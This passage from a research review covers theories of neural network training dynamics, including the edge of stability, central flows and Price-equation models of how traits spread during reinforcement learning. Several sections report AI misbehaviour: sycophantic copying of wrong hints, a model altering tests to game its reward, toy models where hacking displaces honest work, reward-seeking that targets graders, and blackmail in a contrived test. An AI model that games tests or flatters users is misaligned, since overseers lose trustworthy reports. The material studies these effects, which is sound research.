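With this value, the equation describes ordinary downhill motion without the part that would change the sharpness. The resulting path is called a central flow. A more general version covers any number of unstable directions and reduces to ordinary downhill motion when there are none.

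The central flow predicts the position of every weight over time, which is much more detailed than predicting a loss curve. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the swings. The flow also explains why the loss curve is uneven. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, and the swings add a fluctuating amount to it.

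Cohen and colleagues derived similar flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. These flows show that the optimizer steers towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

Central flows are between a derived theory and a phenomenological law. Their derivation starts from the update rule, but it is informal and relies on the experimental finding that sharpness stays near its limit. They also cover only full-batch training. Finding an equivalent for small batches is an open problem, so nobody can yet use a central flow to predict the path of a language model's weights.

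### Curvature at 7 billion weights

Sharpness is hard to measure in a large model because the standard methods need many calculations with second derivatives, which the fast attention code used for large models often doesn't support. Most studies have therefore used networks of around 10 million weights. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, analysed an alternative called critical sharpness, which needs less computation. It is defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would increase the loss. Finding η_c takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, because a search that doubles or halves the trial learning rate quickly narrows the range.

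Sharpness and critical sharpness can differ considerably. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is the average curvature across all directions, weighted by the squared gradient in each. If 1 percent of the squared gradient lies in a direction with curvature 1,000 and the rest in directions with curvature 10, the critical sharpness is about 20, although the sharpness is 1,000. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, sharpness rose gradually, but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped to the limit.

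Kalra and colleagues trained small GPT-style language models with AdamW. For Adam, the relevant curvature is measured after the optimizer has rescaled each weight. Momentum raises the limit on this curvature from 2/η to 38/η at the common setting of 0.9 with no weight decay. The rescaled sharpness fell during learning rate warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose as the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level. This suggests that the edge of stability is relevant to language models trained on mini-batches, even though the exact full-batch theory doesn't cover them.

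In the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose throughout pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion. Progressive sharpening therefore also occurs in a model several hundred times larger than those in most earlier studies.

The evidence for the edge of stability is weaker at this size, because sharpness was compared with the stability limit only in the smaller models. OLMo-2's learning rate fell for almost the whole run, which steadily raised the limit, so the theory predicts rising sharpness. But a rise alone doesn't show that the sharpness was at the limit.

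The same method can measure how large a fine-tuning step can be before it damages what the model already knows. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematical text and pretraining data, and found the largest step that didn't increase the loss on various other texts and tasks. A mixture with about 70 percent pretraining data allowed the largest step overall. They then fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens for each of several mixtures and learning rates. A mixture with about 60 percent pretraining data gave the best compromise between school mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge. The result is promising because a measurement of curvature came close to predicting a useful mixture, but it comes from one model and one pair of tests.

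### Simple laws for representations

Simon and colleagues review several other laws, which describe the activations and weights themselves. In image classifiers at the end of training, the final-layer activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages of the different classes are equally far apart. Theorists have explained this pattern, called neural collapse, as the arrangement that minimizes the cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. According to a second law, the neural feature ansatz, the first layer's weights line up with the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. This law is often very accurate but has been only partly explained.

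A third group of laws follows from symmetry. In the linear network, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so a² − b² stays constant during training with very small steps. Similar conserved quantities exist for the query and key matrices of attention heads. Training on batches breaks these laws slightly, in predictable ways.

### A phase diagram of language models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, look for regularities in how a model transforms a text from layer to layer. At each layer, a document's tokens form a cloud of points in the residual stream. Two order parameters describe the cloud. Document distinguishability measures how far the cloud's centre lies from the average of other documents' tokens, relative to the cloud's spread. Document dimension is the effective number of directions in which the cloud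 is spread. It is 50 if the tokens vary equally in 50 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The pair of values at each layer is a point on a chart, and a document's points from successive layers form a path. Song and colleagues measured these paths for 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports).

They first built 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside the layers of existing language models with random numbers. In 58 of them, mostly those with small random weights, the paths led towards collapse, where all the tokens of a document become nearly identical. In 90, mostly those with large weights, the paths led towards noise, where the tokens spread out in many directions and the documents become hard to tell apart. Only 8 ended mainly between collapse and noise.

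The 8 trained models came from five families and had 28 to 48 layers, but all their paths entered the same central region, typically about a tenth of the way through the network, and stayed there. They typically differed from the group's average position by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with factors of 2 to 25 for untrained networks with the same initialization scheme. Song and colleagues call the central region the working phase. They drew its boundary around the places where trained models end up, so these models lie inside it largely by construction. The close agreement between such different models is more informative.

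To describe the motion, they fitted an equation like that of a particle pushed around by a force and by random kicks:

v(ℓ+1) = c·v(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ)) + noise

Here x(ℓ) is the position at layer ℓ on the chart's logarithmic scales, and v(ℓ) is the change in position since the previous layer. The constant c measures inertia, the tendency to keep moving in the same direction, and the force F depends only on position. The particle moves through the layers of a network with fixed weights, so ℓ counts depth, not training steps. The equation is a fit to measured paths, whereas in the infinite-depth limits of transformers, the motion of the residual stream follows from the architecture.

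For the untrained networks, c was 0.29, and the force near the centre pulled paths in along one direction but pushed them out along another. For the trained models, c was about zero, and the force pulled paths in from every direction. This pull shrinks the gap between two nearby paths by only about 1 percent per layer, and at any single layer the force is smaller than the random kicks.

Song and colleagues then followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through 19 training checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer positions in the working phase jumped from almost none to a large majority, and the inertia fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero. They interpret this as a phase transition, but they had no checkpoint between these two steps, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. As with grokking, confirming a phase transition would require comparing models of different sizes.

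At step 0, before any training, 89 percent of the network's deep-layer positions already fell in the working phase, but its paths were still drifting steadily and only passing through that phase. Position alone therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, so the equation of motion is needed.

The link to behaviour is still a proposal. The two coordinates do predict how accurately a simple classifier can identify a token's document from the model's internal representations, but this accuracy is a property of the representations, not of the text the model writes. Pythia-1.4B also entered the working phase within the first 0.4 percent of its training, after about 1 billion of its 300 billion tokens. Nearly everything that makes a language model capable must come later, so we can infer very little about what a model can do from its being in the working phase. Song and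 colleagues leave open whether additional coordinates could capture more.

### How predictable the weights are

Central flows predict the path of every weight in small networks trained on full batches. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) measures how predictable the weights of language models are in ordinary training, using six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights. Its simplest test checks whether a weight's net movement over the next 5,000 steps is in the same direction as its movement over the last 1,000. A weight that moves steadily would always keep its direction, and one that follows a random walk would keep it half the time. A weight that jitters around a fixed value would keep it a third of the time, because it usually returns after moving away from that value.

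Predictability depended strongly on the kind of weight. Biases and normalization-layer weights, which make up a tiny part of the model, were more predictable than the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. This held for all six model sizes, at all 123 points in training that Wang and colleagues examined, and for two more elaborate measures as well as the simple test. The matrix weights typically kept their direction less than half the time. In the models with 70 million and 160 million weights, the figure fell as low as about 42 percent, which is between the values for a random walk and pure jitter. Small groups of weights within the matrices were much more predictable, but most of these groups changed during training.

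Few of the events in these trajectories occurred in order of model size. For example, one measure of predictability in the query, key and value matrices collapsed after about 20,000 steps in the model with 70 million weights, 71,000 in the one with 160 million and 25,000 in the one with 410 million, but didn't collapse in the largest model. The collapse in the 70-million-weight model came from the random baseline used for comparison, while the values measured for the weights hardly changed.

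Another apparent pattern in the smaller models did not hold in a larger one. In the models with 70 million and 160 million weights, the matrix weights became more persistent around the time the training loss stopped falling. In the 410-million-weight model, they became more persistent while the loss was still falling. There is only one training run for each size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the frequent reversals may be related to the edge of stability. Their data can't confirm or rule this out, because the swings at that edge reverse at every step but the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

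## Theories of how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning

Theories of behaviour can use a model's outputs as their variables, rather than its curvature or internal representations. Each reinforcement learning update makes some kinds of response more probable and others less. Population genetics studies a similar process, in which organisms with different traits leave different numbers of offspring and the population's average trait shifts.

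Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when a trait of a language model spreads or disappears during training although the reward function does not target it. Selective breeding often has the same effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

### The Price equation

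Let P(x, a) be the probability that prompt x comes up and the model answers it with response a. Let s(x, a) be the response's trait score, for example 1 if it agrees with a user's wrong hint and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is T = E[s], where E is the average over P.

A training step multiplies the probability of each prompt and response by some factor ω, which is the new probability divided by the old one. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is exactly 1. The new trait level is E[ωs], and the change is

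ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The trait therefore spreads if the step favours responses that have it. Suppose 20 percent of responses show the trait and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2. Their share rises to 24 percent, and the other responses' probabilities fall by 5 percent so that the total stays at 1. The covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the rise in the trait's share.

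If the score of a given response can itself change by Δs during the step, the equation needs a second term:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a sycophantic response is still sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured from the model's activations, because an updated model may represent the same text differently.

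### Tests on a table and on small language models

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy small enough to write out as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some responses also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The team trained the policy with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The update makes a response more probable if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

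Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. The Price equation reproduced the curves. A trait that appears in no response can't spread this way, even if it would be useful.

The next test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on giving the right answer. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition, and control runs had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

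Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking a model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and checking whether its answer followed the change. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50 percent accurate hints, and in two of the three runs at each of 75 and 90 percent. The effect stayed near zero in the control runs and in those with less accurate hints. Averaged over runs, the estimate from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition.

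The pattern makes sense given the rewards. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so early in training, copying a hint earns more reward than guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. But copying is a poor strategy in the end, because the control model learned to answer 99 percent of the questions by itself. A run that settles on copying hints that are right half the time misses nearly half of the available reward.

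Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion weights as it learned school mathematics problems. They took these features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into a large number of features. To rule out the transmission term, they measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it. The estimated and measured changes per step had a correlation of 0.98. Features correlated with high reward at the start generally became more active but levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore predicted the direction of its change for only a small part of the run.

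### Accounting and forecasting

The close agreement in these tests is less impressive than it looks because the Price equation is an identity. It holds for any training algorithm and any reward, so the estimates could be wrong only through sampling error. Soubki and colleagues needed the updated model to calculate ω, and once that model exists, the trait can be measured directly. They state that the equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them. The experiments show that a practical number of samples is enough for this accounting, at least for short answers. Longer responses could be harder because ω is a product of one ratio for every token and can vary enormously.

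A forecast needs a further assumption that gives ω in terms of things known before the update. Physicists call this a closure. The simplest one is that a response's probability grows in proportion to its advantage:

ω = 1 + η(r − r̄)

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the same prompt, and η is a constant that sets the strength of the update. In the limit of small steps, this becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary biology:

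dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the probability of response i. Putting the assumption into the Price equation gives

ΔT = η · Cov(r, s)

with the covariance taken among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Everything on the right-hand side except η can be estimated by sampling the current model.

Suppose 20 percent of responses have the trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance between trait and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, so with η = 0.1 one step raises the trait's share from 20 to 20.3 percent. Soubki and colleagues suggest suppressing an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty λs from the reward. Under the replicator assumption, λ = 0.2 is just enough to stop this trait from spreading, because it equals the gap in average reward between responses with and without the trait.

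Setting s = r in the same formula shows that the average reward grows at a rate of η times the reward's variance, so a model learns nothing from a prompt on which all its responses earn the same reward. This problem is familiar in practice. Reflection AI, for example, removed tasks on which Beam nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded.

Reflection AI's predictions of Beam's reward gains are forecasts in this stricter sense, because they used only measurements from before training, apart from one fitted constant. They are probably the best evidence so far that a theory of this kind can be useful for a large language model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they account for about 62 percent of the variation. The correlation doesn't show whether the predicted gains were the right size, because doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged.

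Measurements taken before training also can't cover behaviour that appears only later. When Reflection AI trained Beam on programming tasks, a second model judged whether each passing solution was genuine or a reward hack, such as one that altered the tests. The researchers had to keep updating the judge's instructions during the run because Beam kept finding new hacks.

### When one response changes another

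The replicator equation has an exact solution. Each response's probability at time t is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r·t), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, all the correct responses to a prompt grow by the same factor. A trait therefore ends at the level it initially had among correct responses. If it appears in 20 percent of all responses to a prompt but in 30 percent of the correct ones, it rises to 30 percent.

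The results of the hint experiment don't fit this account. Runs with the same settings ended with very different rates of copying, and in some the model copied the hint almost every time. This could be because the replicator equation leaves out random sampling during training and the weights that responses share, which mean that reinforcing one response also changes the probabilities of others.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning reduces a model to a few strategies, derives an equation that includes both. Leaving out some correction factors, the change in the probability of response i is

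Δp_i = η · p_i · Σ_j p_j K_ij A_j + noise

where A_j is the advantage of response j. K_ij measures how much a gradient step that favours response j changes the log-probability of response i. It is the neural tangent kernel again, with responses as the examples. The two responses can belong to different prompts, so rewarding a copied hint on one question can make copying more likely on all of them. The noise comes from the random choice of prompts and responses.

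Beam's training suggests that such effects can reach kinds of tasks the model has not yet trained on. The tasks in the first 83 percent of the run included no web searching, yet Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27 and 83 percent marks. Unwanted habits can presumably spread between tasks in the same way.

The more general equation is closer to a derived theory but harder to use for forecasting, because it requires knowing K for a huge number of pairs of responses, and K can change during training. If reinforcement learning takes place near the lazy regime, as Simon and colleagues suggest for fine-tuning, one measurement of K at the start might be enough for much of the run.

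### How the starting model affects the outcome

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a policy with only three possible behaviours. The policy has one adjustable score θ_i for each behaviour, and the probabilities are proportional to e^θ_i. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes the scores at the rates

dθ_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

The replicator equation corresponds to the same formula without the factor p_i. That factor is there because a behaviour that the policy rarely samples rarely gets reinforced. It changes the outcome when two behaviours earn the same reward.

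Suppose behaviours A and B both earn a reward of 1 and start at 20 and 10 percent, while the third behaviour earns 0. The table gives the solutions of both equations when the overall success rate reaches 90 and 99 percent.

| Success rate | A, replicator | B, replicator | A, gradient | B, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 99% | 66% | 33% | 92% | 7% |

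If behaviours A and B earn the same reward but A starts out twice as common, it stays exactly twice as common under the replicator equation. Geodesic proves that under gradient ascent the ratio of A to B always increases, so an early advantage unrelated to reward can decide which behaviour the policy ends up with. An experiment could distinguish the two equations by varying how common a trait is at the start, using a trait that doesn't affect reward. Geodesic proposes such experiments on language models.

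Sampled updates lead to different outcomes across runs even when two rewarded behaviours start at the same probability. Geodesic showed this by simulating repeated runs. Whichever behaviour the policy happened to sample more often at first got more reinforcement, which made it more likely to be sampled again. Small batches and high learning rates made the outcomes differ more. A similar effect may explain why the runs in the hint experiment differed, though nobody has tested this.

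Geodesic also considers behaviours that earn different rewards. A model can attempt tasks honestly, which works 80 percent of the time, or use a hack that always works. If it starts with 20 percent honest attempts, 1 percent hacks and 79 percent failures, the average reward is 0.17. The score for honest attempts then grows at 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 and the score for hacks at 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083, so honesty spreads about 15 times as fast although it earns less. But once nearly all responses are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts have almost no advantage over the average and the hack slowly takes over. In this model, a good starting point delays the hack but doesn't prevent it. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps might prevent it, although in the sampled version a few lucky hacks early on can still lead a run to the hack.

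Geodesic's last model concerns motives. The reward depends on what the trained model does, not why, so two ways of thinking that lead to the same actions in training are in the same position as A and B. Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought that performed equally well on the training task. The success curves were identical whichever pattern was more common at the start, but behaviour on other tasks depended on which pattern had become dominant.

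*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports such a case in a language model. The starting model was a mixture of two policies, Alice and Bob, each with its own set of prompts, and both sets contained the same underlying questions. Training on Bob's set raised accuracy there and lowered it to zero on Alice's set, while the probability that the model acted as Bob went to 1. The model kept the ability to answer the questions, but training had selected Bob, the policy that didn't use it on Alice's prompts. The experimenters had put both policies into the model themselves, so it remains unclear how often ordinary training creates such mixtures.

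### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the starting model can already do, we should be able to predict much of the result from the starting model. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical datasets. After reinforcement learning, the outputs converged on one dominant pattern from the pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different patterns even when the mixture was the same, so a pattern's frequency in the data doesn't alone determine whether it becomes dominant.

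The starting model also affects which skills improve. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied agents that search for information to answer questions, some of which gained as much as 32 percentage points from reinforcement learning. Selvendran divided the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer. To divide the gain among the roles, Selvendran ran all 16 combinations of the trained and untrained models in them. Better query writing never accounted for more than 15 percent of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for more of it in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, while smaller base models relied on combined improvements in reasoning and deciding whether to search.

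Some traits are in place before reinforcement learning begins. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced several of Gemini's traits to supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering the training examples for such traits worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviour remained when the prompts were dropped but disappeared when a different model wrote the responses to them. This may be a problem for theories whose only variable is a trait score, because training examples can evidently pass a trait to a model without showing it in any form that a filter can detect.

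A strategy that is too rare may never spread. If it occurs in one response out of 10,000, a group of 64 responses contains it less than 1 percent of the time, so most updates can't reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied this rarity. Its base models learned from game records with a skilled player in one game in ten to one in 10,000. The 210 reinforcement learning runs combined seven levels of rarity with three group sizes. With the skilled player in one game out of 100 and groups of four responses, the strategy did not spread in some runs, and the researchers continued training for up to 1,400 steps to see whether it eventually would.

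Other results don't fit the idea that training simply concentrates the model on answers it already favoured. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability of reference solutions to programming problems before and after GRPO. It fell in all nine comparisons, by up to about 6 percent per token, and most where the model's success over several attempts had improved most. GRPO therefore didn't simply sharpen the model towards the reference programs, but it may still have amplified other correct programs that the model could already write.

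Over the run, Beam's policy became more predictable in its final answers, where the typical probability of the tokens it chose rose from about 78 to 94 percent, but slightly less predictable in its reasoning, where that probability fell from about 53 to 50 percent.

The account may break down on novel tasks. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models whose written reasoning turns strange or seemingly nonsensical during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The drift appeared specifically on tasks for which the base model didn't already contain the required behaviour. Koller also proves that this kind of training puts no limit on how far the language can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. That agrees with the Price equation, in which nothing keeps a trait stable if it doesn't affect the reward. But drift into language that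 the starting model would hardly ever produce is difficult to forecast from that model's samples.

### Reward-seeking and varied training

A model can earn high rewards by learning each task, or by working out what the grader wants and supplying it. Safety researchers worry about the second approach, because a model that has learned it might behave well only where it expects to be graded. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, asks when training should favour it. Its toy model sorts every response into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. For two groups, the replicator equation becomes

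dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R − Q)

where p is the share of reward-seeking responses, R is their average reward and Q is the average reward of the rest. *Physics of RL* calls the difference R − Q the skill gap. The model adds that both kinds of response improve with practice. Each has a learnability, which says how quickly it improves, and it improves faster the more often the policy uses it.

Whether reward-seeking takes over therefore depends partly on how quickly each approach improves. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1 percent with a skill advantage of 0.2 over the direct approach, and this advantage shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of about 10 units, as the model masters the task directly. The logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) then rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2, which brings reward-seeking to only about 7 percent. It can still become dominant if its advantage is large, if the direct approach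 improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves quickly enough to overtake a direct approach that was initially just as good.

When a model trains on many tasks, practice on one can make reward-seeking more common, or more effective, on others. If this transfer made the odds in the example rise three times as fast while the gap closed at the same speed, the total rise would be 6 and reward-seeking would reach 80 percent. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, provided that it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. In the paper's simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to win when its starting probability was lower, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

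According to the post, the details of the model shouldn't be taken seriously. The model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". The model also adds up transfer from different tasks linearly, treats reward-seeking as a single number and allows no responses between the direct and reward-seeking approaches. The proposed test is to build language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer.

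One reader of the post wanted the model to include a penalty for maintaining each skill. This would further favour a general strategy that replaces many specialized skills, but a strategy that only supplements them would not be worth learning. Another reader pointed out that transfer across tasks isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic transfers well too. A third argued that the two-way split conflates planning ahead with treating the grading process as something to influence, when a model could do either without the other. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that many different aims do well under training, such as seeking reward over a whole episode or seeking a high return on each action, and that reward-seekers have no special place among them. These objections leave the argument about transfer mostly intact, but they cast doubt on the conclusion that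 the winning general strategy would be reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to explain why a trait becomes more common by measuring the separate training pressures behind the change. The researchers checked it on models in several reinforcement learning pipelines. It goes further than the Price equation, which gives the total effect of selection but not its causes. Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative, and researchers could test these arguments against measured pressures.

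The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a run splits 10,000 updates across 10 environments, each gets 1,000, which may be plenty for learning its particular tricks. If the same 10,000 updates are split across 1,000 environments, each gets only 10, but a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all 10,000. Developers value varied tasks because they favour general skills, but on this account the same variety may also make reward-seeking more likely.

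### Nearly rank-one updates

It may also be possible to forecast behaviour from the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million entries, but a rank-one change to it has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of 4,096 numbers each. Such a change adds a single pattern u to the layer's output to the extent that the input contains a single pattern v.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that keeping only the strongest rank-one part of each matrix's update from reinforcement learning preserved over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning, across eight language models and seven training algorithms. That part also grew almost linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate it from early checkpoints. In pretraining, by contrast, the large matrices of the Pythia models typically kept their direction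 of movement less than half the time.

In principle, one could extrapolate the weights, sample responses from the extrapolated model and score them for any trait, without assuming how reward translates into reweighting. But linear extrapolation would miss a late reversal, such as the switch from honest attempts to hacking in Geodesic's toy model. The 99 percent figure is also for accuracy on reasoning problems, and the part of the update that produces nearly all of that gain may not produce nearly all of the change in sycophancy or any other hitchhiking trait.

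## Assumptions of the theories that large language models break

The laws for how traits spread in reinforcement learning start from the network's responses, so they assume very little about the network itself. Theories derived from the update rule must assume much more. They typically describe an extremely wide network that learns from simple random inputs by gradient descent on a single loss, and they predict the average result of many runs. Language models differ from this description in every respect, though some differences matter much more than others.

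### More tokens than neurons

Most mean-field limits send the width to infinity while the numbers of training examples and steps stay fixed. Beam's residual stream has 5,120 entries, and its pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 4.6 billion per entry. Larger models are no closer to the limit. At a fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, and a well-balanced model needs training tokens in proportion to its weights. Doubling the width therefore requires about four times as many tokens, which doubles the number per entry.

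The result of taking two quantities to infinity can depend on the order. Suppose we fit a linear model with N parameters to P answers that are pure noise. If N is at least P, the model can match every answer. If N is smaller, the best fit captures a fraction N/P of the noise on average. So the model fits all of the noise if N goes to infinity first, and none of it if P does. If both grow but N is always half of P, the model fits half of the noise on average at any size. A joint limit keeps a ratio like this fixed while the quantities grow.

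*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* uses the term "super-wide" for networks whose width goes to infinity while the data stay fixed. According to the paper, this limit overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model. Simon and colleagues point out that an infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so the limit can't explain how the loss depends on model size in a scaling law.

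The difference also shows in the weights. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it amplifies inputs in different directions, and in a random matrix they form a continuous band. Each example in a training step adds a rank-one change. A super-wide network receives too few of these changes to alter the band, so training can only push a handful of singular values out of it. In *Spectral Dynamics*, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way, with similar results at widths of 256 and 2,048. But in GPT-style language models and in networks trained on ImageNet, training reshaped the whole band. The paper attributes this difference to the number of possible outputs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, while Beam chooses among 151,936 tokens.

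Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, solved a joint limit for deep linear networks. The width N, the number of examples P and the number of input dimensions D all go to infinity at fixed ratios, and the theory averages over the random data as well as the random initial weights. Apart from noise in the answers themselves, the loss on new examples is

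test loss = bias + (D/N) · V_width + (D/P) · V_data

V_width measures the variation from the random initial weights, and V_data measures the variation from the random choice of examples. The bias is the error left after averaging many networks with different initial weights and data. This bias also depends on the ratios, so here too averaging can't fully make up for a narrow network. The theory reproduces the two facts that make hyperparameter transfer useful: under μP, wider networks do better and their best learning rate hardly changes.

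The calculation works because a linear network's response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input. The theory can therefore replace the training set with a single average input, weighting each example by its current error. Each order parameter then has only one entry for each pair of training steps. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, that is a million entries, compared with a trillion in the theory for nonlinear networks.

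A nonlinear function rules out this shortcut because it acts on each example separately. Montanari and Urbani let the data grow with the number of weights in a nonlinear two-layer network, but they had to approximate the network's errors by Gaussian random functions. A joint limit for language models would need to handle many nonlinear layers. It would also have to let the number of training steps, which Bordelon and Pehlevan keep fixed, grow, and specify how depth, the number of heads, the context length and the vocabulary grow with the width.

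### Gaussian inputs and real text

In most solvable models, each input is a list of independent Gaussian numbers. No direction is special, and a moderately large sample represents the whole distribution well. Text instead consists of discrete tokens, and by Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If Beam's vocabulary followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up 8 percent of all text, and the token ranked 100,000th would appear once in about 1.25 million tokens. Almost half of random million-token batches would not contain that token.

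Theorists can build some of this unevenness into their models. Bordelon and Pehlevan also solved their linear network for inputs whose variance follows a power law across directions, and found that its loss fell as a power law during training. The hierarchical structure of language is harder to include. Words form phrases and phrases form clauses, so the few earlier tokens that help predict the next one can be almost anywhere.

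Finding those tokens can be most of the difficulty. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit indicates whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even, so for every output the model has to find the right three bits among 560 possible combinations. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped abruptly each time the model learned one more output. With an added bias that steered attention to the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

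Small changes to the data made the task impossible. With 32 input bits, models could still learn outputs that depended on very few or on nearly all of the bits, but not those in between. In a second task, lengthening the sequences made learning abrupt instead of smooth, even with the same number of tokens per batch.

The long waits resemble the plateaus of teacher-student models, where a neuron must learn a direction from a very weak signal. Simple data can therefore reproduce the kind of delay that occurs in transformers. Predicting when the delay will end requires knowing the pattern the model must learn, and nobody can write that pattern down for natural text.

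Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs both a theory of deep learning and a theory of data, whereas some critics conclude that it needs only the latter. No learning method can generalize on arbitrary data, so the success of neural networks must depend on some structure in real datasets. Simon and colleagues hope that a small set of statistics captures the relevant structure. Encouragingly, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a scaling law from two measured exponents. Two numbers may be enough to predict the loss, which averages over all tokens, but they seem much less likely to be enough to predict when a model learns a particular skill.

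### Optimizers and training stages

Most of the convergence theorems assume gradient flow or plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers train language models with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW. The choice of optimizer affects even simple predictions, such as how the learning rate should change with batch size. Simon and colleagues describe a well-known rule for stochastic gradient descent, which scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The square-root rule for Adam scales it with the square root of the batch size. For a batch 16 times as large, the first rule multiplies the learning rate by 16, while the second multiplies it by 4.

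This gap is closing, since μP and some of the limits for transformers now cover adaptive optimizers. But Simon and colleagues still list as an open question why adaptive optimizers, including the newer Muon, train language models better than stochastic gradient descent does.

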